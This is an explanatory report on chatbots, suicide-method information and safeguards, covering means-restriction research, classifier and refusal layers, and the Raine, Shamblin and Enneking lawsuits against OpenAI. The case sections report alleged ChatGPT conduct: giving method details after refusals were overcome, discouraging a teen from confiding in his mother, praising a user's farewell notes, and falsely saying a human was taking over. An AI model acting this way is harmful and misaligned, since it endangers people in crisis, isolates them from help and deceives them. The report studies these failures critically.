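# Chatbots and suicide-method information in long private conversations

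## Why detail about suicide methods matters, and how chatbots are meant to withhold it

If you are thinking about suicide, you can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada. Elsewhere, the Find A Helpline directory lists numbers for local services.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply to written messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. People use chatbots for schoolwork, programming and advice, and some use them to talk about wanting to die. Those conversations are private and can be long. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend.

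Bereaved families have alleged in court that chatbots contributed to suicides, in some cases by giving method information. This is practical detail about how to die by suicide, such as what to use, how well it works or how to obtain it. The large AI companies try to build their chatbots to withhold it. The reasons come from suicide research that long predates chatbots, and they depend on how a suicidal crisis unfolds.

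### Ideation, planning and intent

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. Planning begins when a person works out how, when or where to act. Intent is the resolve to act. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, places these on a spectrum that continues through preparation to an attempt. People do not move through these stages in a fixed order, and they can shift toward crisis and back toward stability, "sometimes within a single conversation".

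Studies that question people several times a day support this. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* describes a study in which 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated their suicidal thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, a sizeable jump, with no steady trend up or down. This suggests that suicidal thoughts can go from low to high intensity within a few hours. Swings of that size may not be general, because people with a recent attempt are not typical of everyone who has suicidal thoughts. But *Proximal Risk for Suicide*, the plan for a similar study, also treats it as established that crises are typically brief. A judgement about someone's risk may therefore become wrong over the course of an evening.

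No one can reliably predict who will act on suicidal thoughts. Past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors, but a chatbot usually has no access to that history. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

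### What restricting access does

Means restriction aims to prevent suicide by making a method harder to reach. It needs no such prediction, because it covers everyone. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* sets out the reasoning. If crises are short and people tend to prefer a particular method, an obstacle may delay an attempt until the worst has passed. And if the restricted method is highly lethal, more people survive even when some switch to another.

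*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews, which covered 179 separate studies from 32 countries. The studies compared deaths before and after a restriction, or compared a population that the restriction covered with one that it did not. One high-quality review pooled 12 studies of physical barriers at particular sites and found that deaths there fell to about 9% of their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 3% to 27%). Bans on a class of dangerous products had a smaller effect on deaths by the restricted method, but they applied to whole countries. In the better studies of those bans, deaths by that method fell by 28% to 61%, and suicides by all methods together fell by 7% to 45%. Limits on how much of one common product a customer could buy at a time had more modest results. Hospital admissions fell by 11% to 31% in five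 of six studies, and the evidence on deaths was mixed.

The total for all methods matters most, because it includes people who switch methods and die. When 13 countries made one widely available means less dangerous, deaths by that method fell in every country, but deaths by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, an analysis of police and hospital data, also found that deaths by another method rose after the country restricted a class of products. That rise was small compared with the fall in deaths involving the restricted products, and the overall suicide rate dropped markedly.

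Evidence from barriers at single sites is less clear. One pooled analysis in Steeg and colleagues' overview found that deaths fell 86% at the restricted sites and rose 44% at sites nearby, although the fall outweighed the rise. Another estimated a 46% rise elsewhere, which was not statistically significant. Its interval ran from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%, which is too wide to rule out substantial displacement.

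How many lives are saved by restricting access to a suicide method therefore depends on how many people switch to another method and how lethal that method is. A person who meets an obstacle and does not know what else to do may stop, or may choose something survivable. Someone who can get a well-informed comparison of the alternatives loses part of that protection. This is my inference rather than the finding of a particular study, because researchers have measured what happens when access changes but hardly ever what happens when a person's knowledge changes.

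No study in Steeg and colleagues' overview tested that last step directly. The team also rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, many reviews counted the same few sites, and nearly all the evidence on measures other than product bans comes from rich countries.

### What publicity does

Research on news coverage bears more directly on the effect of information. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that counted suicides before and after media reports. In the weeks after reports of a celebrity's death by suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, from 14 studies). When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, from 11 studies). General reporting about suicide had no clear effect.

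The larger rise for the same method fits imitation, but it does not isolate the effect of the detail, because those readers learned of the death and the method together. The size of the rise also varies widely from case to case. *The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides* counted 872 suicides in South Korea in the three weeks before an actress's death in 2008 and 1,415 in the three weeks after it, a rise of 62%. After a former president's death the following year, the rise was 5%, which is within the range of chance. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites analyses from the United States, Canada and Australia that each found about 10% more suicides after one actor's death in 2014, even though efforts to improve coverage in Canada and Australia had succeeded.

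The World Health Organization (WHO) has turned this research into advice for journalists, most recently in *Preventing suicide* (2023). Rules for speaking publicly about suicide without raising risk are called safe messaging. WHO asks journalists to leave out the method, the location and the contents of farewell notes, and to avoid presenting suicide as a solution or as the result of a single cause. If an editor decides that the method must appear, WHO advises mentioning it once, in general terms and well away from the headline. WHO also asks journalists to include accurate information about where to find help and to publish more stories of people who came through a suicidal crisis, which studies link to fewer suicides.

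Journalists respond, at least in part, to guidelines on reporting suicide. In *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) found that after guidelines came out, news items were 33% more likely to follow the rule against describing the method. Only three studies measured deaths, and their pooled estimate was a 3% fall, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, so the guidelines have not been shown to save lives.

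None of this research was on chatbots. Barriers change physical access, and news reports reach millions of people who did not ask for the information, whereas a chatbot answers one person who did. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues even excluded studies of online searching, the nearest older equivalent, because those studies could not separate searches for help from searches for harm. A sceptic can fairly object that someone who asks for method information will find it elsewhere, so a refusal changes little. The best reply is that delay can help because crises are short, and a person who has to spend another hour looking may call someone or fall asleep in that time. This is plausible and fits the evidence on access, but nobody has measured the effect for chatbots.

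### How a chatbot differs from a search engine or a book

A book is the same for every reader. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the user has to open them, judge them and work out what applies. For more than a decade, search companies have shown a crisis number above the results of searches about suicide. This is fairly simple when each query is handled separately.

A chatbot does work that readers would otherwise have to do themselves. It can tailor an answer to the circumstances a person has described, compare options, and resolve confusion or hesitation when the person asks a follow-up question. This help is what makes chatbots useful for recipes or tax forms, but with suicide methods it removes the difficulties that means restriction relies on.

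A turn is one message, by the user or the chatbot, and a session is one continuous conversation. To write each reply, the model processes the new message together with the earlier turns, up to the amount of text it can take in at once, called the context window. If a session outgrows the window, the software has to drop or condense the oldest part. Many products also have a memory feature, which stores facts from past sessions and adds them to new ones. So a disclosure of suicidal thoughts may or may not still be available to the model many turns later, depending on the length of the session and the design of the product.

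A chatbot that remembers what a person said last week has more context for interpreting an ambiguous question from them today. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can also carry harmful beliefs from one session to the next and deepen dependence on the chatbot, while the product still misses a pattern of rising risk. They are also concerned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. Agreement is a poor default with someone who feels hopeless. A skilled therapist acknowledges the person's pain and also gently questions the conclusion they have drawn from it.

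### The layers of protection

When a user asks a chatbot about suicide methods, several mechanisms are meant to prevent a harmful answer, some inside the model and some around it.

Withholding this information starts with written rules for how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should act, including how they should respond to indirect signs of suicide risk. Other companies put their rules in usage policies. Saltz and Leibowicz compared six developers as of February 2026 and found some public policy on suicide and self-harm at all of them except the Chinese company DeepSeek. Written rules don't change a model's behaviour by themselves, but they give the staff who train and test it a standard to work to.

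Developers use refusal training to teach a language model to withhold dangerous information. The model first learns from a vast body of text, which may well include material about suicide. Developers then train it further on example conversations and graded replies, so that it becomes likely to respond to a dangerous request by refusing and offering support. They also have people attack the model to look for failures, a practice known as red-teaming. Refusal training changes how likely each reply is but does not reliably erase what the model has learned, so the same model can refuse a request in one setting and answer it in another.

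Chatbot replies in these conversations are hard to grade. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to good and bad replies, and says that clinicians wrote model answers and rated the chatbot's output. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Presumably few of them would have disagreed about giving out method information, and the disputes are more likely to concern tone and how far to continue the conversation.

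Classifiers are separate models that work alongside the main model and score messages or conversations for risks such as self-harm. The company chooses the threshold score that triggers a response. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's Gemini responds to a high score by showing crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. Meta offers a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm to outside developers who build on its models, and those developers decide whether to switch it on. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more novelists, nurses and students.

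A crisis banner is a notice in the product, usually with a helpline number, that a classifier can trigger. Anthropic's Claude has one. Because the banner comes from the surrounding software, it can appear even when the model fails to detect the risk. But it doesn't change or remove the model's reply, so a harmful answer stays on the screen.

As a last step, some companies may have staff read a conversation that appears to show a threat to the user's own life. Reviewers can weigh context that a score leaves out, but there are few of them relative to the number of messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

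These layers can fail together. All the companies in Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison had at least a filter for single messages. Such a filter is weakest against a session-level signal, meaning evidence of risk that appears only across many messages or several sessions. For example, a question that looks harmless alone may follow an hour of despair. At the same time, the model's refusals may weaken through drift, a gradual shift away from how a chatbot answers at the start of a conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem and has since added safeguards for long conversations.

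When a layer detects danger, a company has three broad responses, which it can combine. Blocking means withholding the information or ending the conversation. Redirecting means replying with support and pointing the user to a helpline, a clinician or a trusted person. Reporting means telling someone outside the conversation, such as a reviewer, a parent, a contact the user has chosen or the police. The most forceful outcome of reporting is active rescue, in which emergency services go to a person at risk without their consent.

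Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation may in effect abandon someone in crisis, and that a phone number alone is no substitute for the safety plan a clinician would draw up with a patient. Reporting a user breaks a confidence, and some users will say less if they expect to be reported. Some people already avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hospital stay, and a police visit can itself be dangerous for members of minority groups.

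### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* applied the first figure to the 800 million weekly users of the time and arrived at about 1.2 million people. OpenAI does not appear to have released a newer estimate.

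The company called these figures an initial analysis and warned that they could change materially as its definitions and methods changed. The estimate is difficult mainly because few users show these signs. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) really do show explicit signs, a classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everybody else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 5,000 by mistake. A raw count of flags would then put the share at 0.63%, about four times the true figure. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.4% would cut the count by about 1,000 people, even with no change in the users. These error rates are invented for the example. OpenAI gave no error rates or margin of error for its estimate.

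The figure for users can also be too low, because it covers only explicit signs. It leaves out people who hint and may miss people who hide their reasons. A sign of planning or intent also doesn't mean that a death is near, as Litman's estimate for people at high risk shows. The largest gap for this report is that neither percentage measures how many people asked ChatGPT for method information or how many received it.

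## Seven months of conversations: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, and his parents, Matthew and Maria, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. On 26 August 2025, they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, becoming the first family to bring a wrongful-death case against the company. They also brought claims of negligence and strict product liability (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

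The fullest public account of the conversations is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, prepared that October. It sets out what the family hopes to prove. The lawyers chose which messages to quote, and OpenAI disputes how the complaint portrays the conversations.

### From schoolwork to a suicidal crisis

According to the lawyers, Adam at first asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish verbs. He asked which universities were hard to get into and what to study if he wanted to become a doctor. In October 2024 he used it to learn California's driving rules.

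In late autumn he began to write about himself. He said he felt lonely, bored and numb, and that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. When he wrote that life seemed meaningless, it discussed schools of philosophy and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family. The lawyers object that ChatGPT did not suggest a mental health professional at this stage, though few of these messages would look dangerous if read one at a time.

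In December, Adam wrote that his anxiety got very bad and that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible, although he said he never acted on such thoughts. ChatGPT told him that he was not alone, that he had no reason to feel ashamed, and that many people with anxiety find comfort in imagining a way out. The reply is kind, but as the lawyers quote it, ChatGPT did not ask how serious the thoughts were or suggest where to get help.

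The family alleges that ChatGPT was giving Adam method information by January 2025. The lawyers say he repeatedly asked about a method and ChatGPT answered in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources, then continued when he asked for more. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but Adam overcame the refusals. On 21 March, one refusal lasted a single turn.

By that date he had already told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Earlier in March he had asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and it answered that he was describing suicidal ideation. When he said that he had made preparations many times and stopped, it called this active ideation and told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. He also sent a series of messages saying that he would end his life that night. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT responded to each one by gently suggesting that he reach out for help,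 then continued the conversation.

They describe four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, all of which Adam reported to ChatGPT. After the first, it consoled him and then discussed how the method worked. After the second, he sent a photograph of an injury and asked if anyone would notice, and ChatGPT suggested how to make the injury less visible. After the third, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. After the fourth, it gave first-aid advice and again suggested that he see someone, but when he played down the injuries, it began discussing his depression.

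Even in the family's account, ChatGPT pointed Adam toward help several times, but it also discouraged him from seeking it. A few hours after the warning on 27 March, he described a difficult talk with his mother, and ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. When he then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. This may be the most damaging exchange in the complaint, because Adam was proposing to involve another person himself, which is what redirecting a user to help is supposed to achieve.

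The lawyers allege that in the last week ChatGPT discussed his plans in admiring terms and offered to help him write to his parents. Before dawn on 11 April, hours before he died, he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked about them. ChatGPT gave a technical assessment, wrote that it knew what he was asking, and invited him to talk.

### What the message counts show

The family's lawyers report that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also report that OpenAI's classifier, which estimated the probability that Adam's messages and images contained self-harm content, flagged 377 messages. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%.

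The lawyers emphasize that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That ratio is hard to interpret because a chatbot's replies are usually longer than the messages they answer, and a reply that gives a suicide helpline number counts as a mention just as a harmful reply does. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that a Washington Post analysis of account data from the family's attorneys found 74 warnings against suicide. At least some of ChatGPT's mentions were therefore attempts to help.

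The flags are more informative, though each one is weak evidence. More than half of them scored 50% or lower, and a single message with a middling score could come from a student writing an essay or from someone worried about a friend. If OpenAI had acted only on scores above 90%, it would have acted on 23 messages in seven months, or about three a month. The classifier also gave a self-harm score of 0% to the clearest danger sign, the photograph Adam sent on his last night. The lawyers do not explain this score. One plausible reason is that the classifier scored the picture without the months of messages before it, and the picture alone did not look alarming.

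The lawyers, citing OpenAI's documentation, also say that the classifier detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure can be consistent with a score of 0%, because accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects something as rare as suicidal messages. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right about nearly every message on ChatGPT while missing all the suicidal ones.

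*News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the plaintiffs' side, gives the number of chats a day over time and the share that contained self-harm language. The last column below is the product of the two.

| Month in 2025 | Chats a day | Share with self-harm language | Implied number a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | a few dozen | 1.6% | fewer than 1 |
| March | 200 | 11% | about 22 |
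| April | 300 | 17% | about 51 |

The share matters because Adam was also using ChatGPT far more. Someone who writes ten times as many messages will set off about ten times as many flags even if nothing in their life has changed. If the share had stayed at 1.6%, 300 chats a day would have produced about five with self-harm language. The implied figure for April is about ten times that, which heavier use alone can't explain, so the subject of the conversations had changed as well. A reviewer would have to compare one week with another to see this session-level signal.

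These figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The lawyers say that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. A steady rise over the 19 weeks would give roughly 220 flags, well short of 377, so some weeks must have been far above 20. Chats with "self-harm language" also rose, but about 51 a day in April would be more than 350 a week, so the term must cover much more than the classifier flagged.

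It is also unclear when anyone could have seen the scores. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems documented Adam's decline in real time, but in that passage they do not explain how they obtained the numbers. A score that OpenAI stored in March 2025 would show that the company had a warning, whereas one calculated later from the saved messages would show only that a warning was available. The lawyers also write that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations and that this "would have revealed" the danger, which suggests that they do not claim it was applied to Adam's account.

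The pattern looks easier to use in hindsight than it would have been at the time. These records cover one person who is known to have died, so they cannot show how many other users had a similar rise in the same months and survived. That number is needed to estimate how many people an alarm would have interrupted or exposed for each death it might have prevented. But the signs in Adam's case were unusually strong. He had reported attempts and named dates, and ChatGPT's memory feature had, according to the lawyers, recorded that he was 16. Oman Observer quotes Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who has studied how chatbots judge suicidal ideation, as calling them potentially an "incredible resource" for young people but "really stupid" at recognising when to pass a case to someone with more expertise.

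The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations because it already stopped others. ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, and it refused when Adam asked for an image of a famous person. The comparison works well for plain requests for method information, which a filter can check one at a time, much like requests for song lyrics. It works less well for the slow change shown in the table, because the company would have had to decide when a worrying trend justified stepping in.

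### The dispute over ChatGPT's rules

The lawsuit the Raines filed in August alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, without adequate testing. The October version added a more serious accusation, that OpenAI had twice removed protections against suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep people using ChatGPT. *News Alert* describes this as a change from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". OpenAI publishes its rules, so readers can check part of the claim.

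The family's lawyers say that from July 2022 ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm, but the guidelines they reproduce in the complaint are narrower. These list self-harm as one of several kinds of "inappropriate content" that ChatGPT had to refuse, and define it as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A request for method information easily fits that definition, but it is less clear that a message from someone who feels hopeless does. Fortune (2023) described guidelines with the same date and also reported that ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for inappropriate content. This supports the family's claim that a refusal rule existed, but not their claim about how much it covered.

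The first change came five days before the launch of GPT-4o, when OpenAI published its *Model Spec* (2024). On mental health, it told the chatbot to give users space to feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers quote this correctly, then argue that staying in the conversation became ChatGPT's main instruction and that the ban on encouraging self-harm came second.

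The document, however, ranks the instruction to stay in the conversation below the ban on enabling self-harm. "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm" is a rule, which users and developers cannot override, and it comes with an example in which the chatbot refuses to give advice on suicide. The instruction to stay in the conversation is a default, which they can override, and the sentence after it refers back to the rule. OpenAI also described the document as a first draft that it had not yet used in that form, although parts of it came from earlier training material. Its publication date therefore does not show whether or when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

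OpenAI (2025) released a much longer version on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death. The lawyers correctly point out that suicide and self-harm are missing from its section on disallowed content and appear instead under "Take extra care in risky situations". In the 2024 draft, the self-harm rule was next to the rule on chemical and biological weapons, but in 2025 OpenAI put only the weapons rule in the disallowed category.

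But the rule kept the same authority after the move. "Do not encourage self-harm" has its own heading at the highest level, which OpenAI calls the platform level, and no user or developer can override it. The example beneath it is a direct request for method information. In the approved reply, the chatbot declines, expresses sympathy, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening. *News Alert* omits this rule and presents the ban as if it had been reduced to an instruction to take care. The complaint quotes the rule, but the lawyers argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

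One instruction did become firmer. In 2024 the chatbot "should not" change or quit a conversation about mental health, and in 2025 it should "never" do so. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that it was contradictory to require ChatGPT both to keep going and to avoid enabling self-harm. The written rules are compatible, because a chatbot can withhold method information and keep talking, as the approved reply does. But they may conflict more in training. A model that has learned to keep a distressed person talking would have more long conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can weaken in those. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the published rules can't confirm it.

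The lawyers have less support for their further claim that the rules behind GPT-4o's launch forbade ChatGPT to ask what a user intended, which they say left it unable to tell which requests were really about suicide. Under the 2024 draft, ChatGPT was to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The 2025 version does ban asking about intent, but the ban is in the section on illicit behaviour and applies to questions asked to decide whether to refuse.

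ChatGPT should have refused to give the method information that the family says it gave, according to the published rules current when Adam died. This counts against the claim that OpenAI had decided to permit such answers. It may help the family's simpler claims of defect and negligence, because OpenAI had written down a standard and the product allegedly fell short of it for months. The company had also warned in the February document that the models in use did "not yet fully reflect" the rules. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day of the lawsuit, describes much the same intended behaviour. It says ChatGPT is trained not to comply when someone says they want to hurt themselves, and to steer them toward help.

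### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied that it was to blame in a court filing on 25 November 2025. The company called Adam's death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of his chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI's lawyers first argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". They added that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and that they had ignored his cries for help.

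The figure of 100 referrals contradicts the family's account less than it first appears to. Edelson PC itself describes ChatGPT adding crisis resources to some of the answers in which it gave method information. A referral does not undo a harmful answer that comes with it, and a count of referrals leaves out what else was in those replies. The count does undermine any suggestion that ChatGPT never directed Adam to help. The lawyers' claim that it "often gave no warnings at all" could also be true, since 100 referrals would leave most of several months of conversation without one. OpenAI's point about the people around Adam rests on what a teenager in crisis told a chatbot, and it is hard to reconcile with the exchange in which ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his mother.

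OpenAI also pointed to risks that existed before Adam used its product. Bloomberg Law reports that, according to the filing, he had told ChatGPT about several years of significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The family's complaint largely agrees, quoting Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides disagree about what this history implies. OpenAI takes it to suggest that the cause lay elsewhere, and it does strengthen the company's argument that he might have died anyway. But research on means restriction suggests that the means available during a crisis affect who dies, and a long history also makes a person more vulnerable to a harmful answer.

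The company also argued that Adam had obtained detailed information about suicide from other sources, including a website and at least one other AI service. If so, a refusal by ChatGPT might not have kept the information from him, which is the sceptic's objection from the previous section. The family can reply that a website doesn't answer follow-up questions or assess a photograph, and they allege that ChatGPT did both.

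Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also called Adam's use unauthorised, because its terms exclude people under 18 and prohibit use for suicide or self-harm. It further cited a limitation of liability, under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat its output as their only source of facts. Edelson called the filing disturbing. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, he said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and faults Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was designed to act.

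Only the court can decide whether such terms bind a 16-year-old, or parents who never agreed to them. The argument is weak as an account of how to keep people safe. A ban on discussing suicide in the terms of use is hard to reconcile with published rules that tell the chatbot to stay in those conversations. OpenAI would also find it harder to rely on its rule against users under 18 if its product had stored the fact that Adam was 16.

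The parties will probably contest causation most. The family has to connect ChatGPT's conduct to Adam's death. They say it gave him practical knowledge that he used. They also say it affirmed his hopelessness and drew him away from people who might have intervened. The evidence for the first claim is more concrete, since the lawyers can compare a reply with what he did next. The second depends on how months of conversation affected Adam's thinking, which is far harder to separate from the effects of illness and the rest of his life.

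### What the transcripts can establish

Most of the public evidence consists of extracts. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. It said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. On 17 December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what became public.

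An authentic extract can show that ChatGPT gave a particular answer at a particular time, and whether that answer contained method information and so broke OpenAI's own rule. The rest of the conversation might explain what led to such an answer, but the answer would still break the rule.

Extracts are a much less reliable guide to how ChatGPT behaved overall. For example, the chronology in the amended complaint ends the last conversation with a reply in which ChatGPT describes Adam's wish to die as a result of being tired. Some 60 paragraphs later, the lawyers quote more of the same reply, including ChatGPT's request that he talk before he does anything final. The longer version is still a poor response to someone in immediate danger, but it reads differently. Elsewhere, the lawyers reduce one of ChatGPT's refusals to a few words in brackets and then quote at length from the answer that followed.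 They also date one exchange about Adam's parents inconsistently, placing it five days before his death in the opening pages and the day before his death in the chronology.

OpenAI's count of referrals is selective in a similar way. Without the surrounding text, a reader can't tell whether ChatGPT gave a referral instead of method information or alongside it, or whether the 100 referrals were spread evenly over the months or stopped when the danger was greatest. A reader could check both in the full transcripts, and also see how much of the conversation was about other things. Oman Observer describes Adam's father reading for hours through conversations about politics, philosophy, girls and books as well as suicide.

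Even complete transcripts would not show how much of the conversation the model had available for each reply, because the software may have dropped part of a long conversation. OpenAI notes in its February 2025 rules that the user may not know which parts remain. The family's lawyers write that ChatGPT had "the full history" of Adam's ideation when it answered him on 21 March, but confirming this would require OpenAI's internal records of what went into each reply. Transcripts also cannot show what Adam did away from the screen, or what he would have done if ChatGPT had refused.

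### The coordinated proceeding

Other families and users sued OpenAI in several California counties over the following months. In November 2025 seven of them asked the courts to manage their cases together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had brought a separate case.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) created a proceeding called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431. JCCP stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, California's procedure for placing similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge, who can decide shared questions once. The order covers 12 cases, including Shamblin v. OpenAI and Enneking v. OpenAI, which concern the deaths of two adults. In some of the others, living plaintiffs allege psychological harm,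 so the proceeding is not limited to suicide.

The immediate effect for the Raines was delay, because Murphy stayed all 12 cases until a coordination trial judge was assigned. The stay stopped new motions about evidence and further disputes over whether the complaints were legally adequate, but lawyers still had to keep negotiating over evidence they had already requested. The Superior Court of California recommended San Francisco as the site. Its order decided how to manage the lawsuits, but set no trial date and made no finding about what ChatGPT did or whether it contributed to anyone's death.

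On 27 February, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the court would assign a judge to the group of cases within days. It also said that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new cases, which it expected to join the same proceeding. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the legal organisations behind the request for coordination, announced three new suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five new private complaints against the company that week, alongside separate suits by eight state attorneys general.

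## Two adult cases: Shamblin v. OpenAI and Enneking v. OpenAI

Two of the lawsuits in the coordinated California proceeding concern adults who died by suicide in the summer of 2025: Zane Shamblin, 23, and Joshua Enneking, 26. Both families allege that GPT-4o encouraged their sons toward suicide and that ChatGPT falsely told each man that other people would step in.

The public evidence about Zane is unusually complete. The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026) includes a timestamped log of his entire last conversation, so readers can check the lawyers' account against it. CNN reporters Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera say in *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready* that they reviewed that conversation and excerpts from thousands of pages of earlier ones.

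### Zane Shamblin's earlier conversations

Zane began using ChatGPT for coursework at Texas A&M University in October 2023. When he asked a month later how it was going, it replied that it was a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned that he was putting off finding a therapist, and it encouraged him to see one. By the end of that year it was greeting him like an old friend, in his own slang. The family's lawyers attribute the change to GPT-4o and its memory feature. Zane's writing style probably contributed too, since chatbots tend to match the user's.

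On 2 June 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. According to The Lanier Law Firm, the conversation lasted almost four hours and ChatGPT mentioned a suicide helpline twice. It gave the helpline again when he wondered whether he would obtain the means. The lawyers object that it did so in passing, while assuring him that it would always be there.

His family saw none of this, but they had noticed that something was wrong. He had stopped answering calls, and his phone's location had not changed for days. When the phone's battery died, his parents asked the police to check on him, and on 17 June officers broke down his door and found him alive. ChatGPT described the check as a violation. The next day, when he asked about his parents' messages, it told him that he did not owe his parents a quick answer. On 4 July it offered to help him write a short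 message to his family, but the lawyers quote many more replies approving of his silence.

### The final conversation by the clock

The last conversation lasted four hours and 34 minutes, from 11:36 p.m. on 24 July to 4:11 a.m. Zane sent about 90 messages, and ChatGPT answered nearly all of them within a second or two. The table is based on the log and uses Texas time.

| Time | What Zane wrote | How ChatGPT replied |
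|---|---|---|
| 11:40 p.m. | Hinted that he was about to end his life | Offered to keep him company |
| 12:03 a.m. | Said he had written farewell notes | Praised them |
| 12:29 a.m. | Mentioned that he had the means with him | Joked about it |
| 1:23 a.m. | Said roughly when he meant to act | Offered some light questions |
| 1:33 a.m. | Described practical preparations for his death | Praised his care for others and said it would not stop him, but added that staying would not be weak |
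| 1:51 a.m. | Mentioned, in a long message about food, that he had planned to die the night before | Discussed the food |
| 2:06 a.m. | Asked why he was stalling | Told him that he was not stalling |
| 3:54 a.m. | Said it was time | Praised him and said goodbye |
| 4:08:24 a.m. | Said he was on the point of acting | Said a human was taking over |
| 4:08:46 a.m. | Sent almost the same message | Repeated the claim and gave the 988 helpline |
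| 4:11 a.m. | Sent a last version | Praised him and said goodbye |

ChatGPT gave Zane the helpline once, more than three and a half hours after he mentioned having the means with him and less than two and a half minutes before the last reply. For much of the night it had run a game of questions about his death, such as what his last meal would be and how he wanted people to remember him. It asked him several times whether he was ready.

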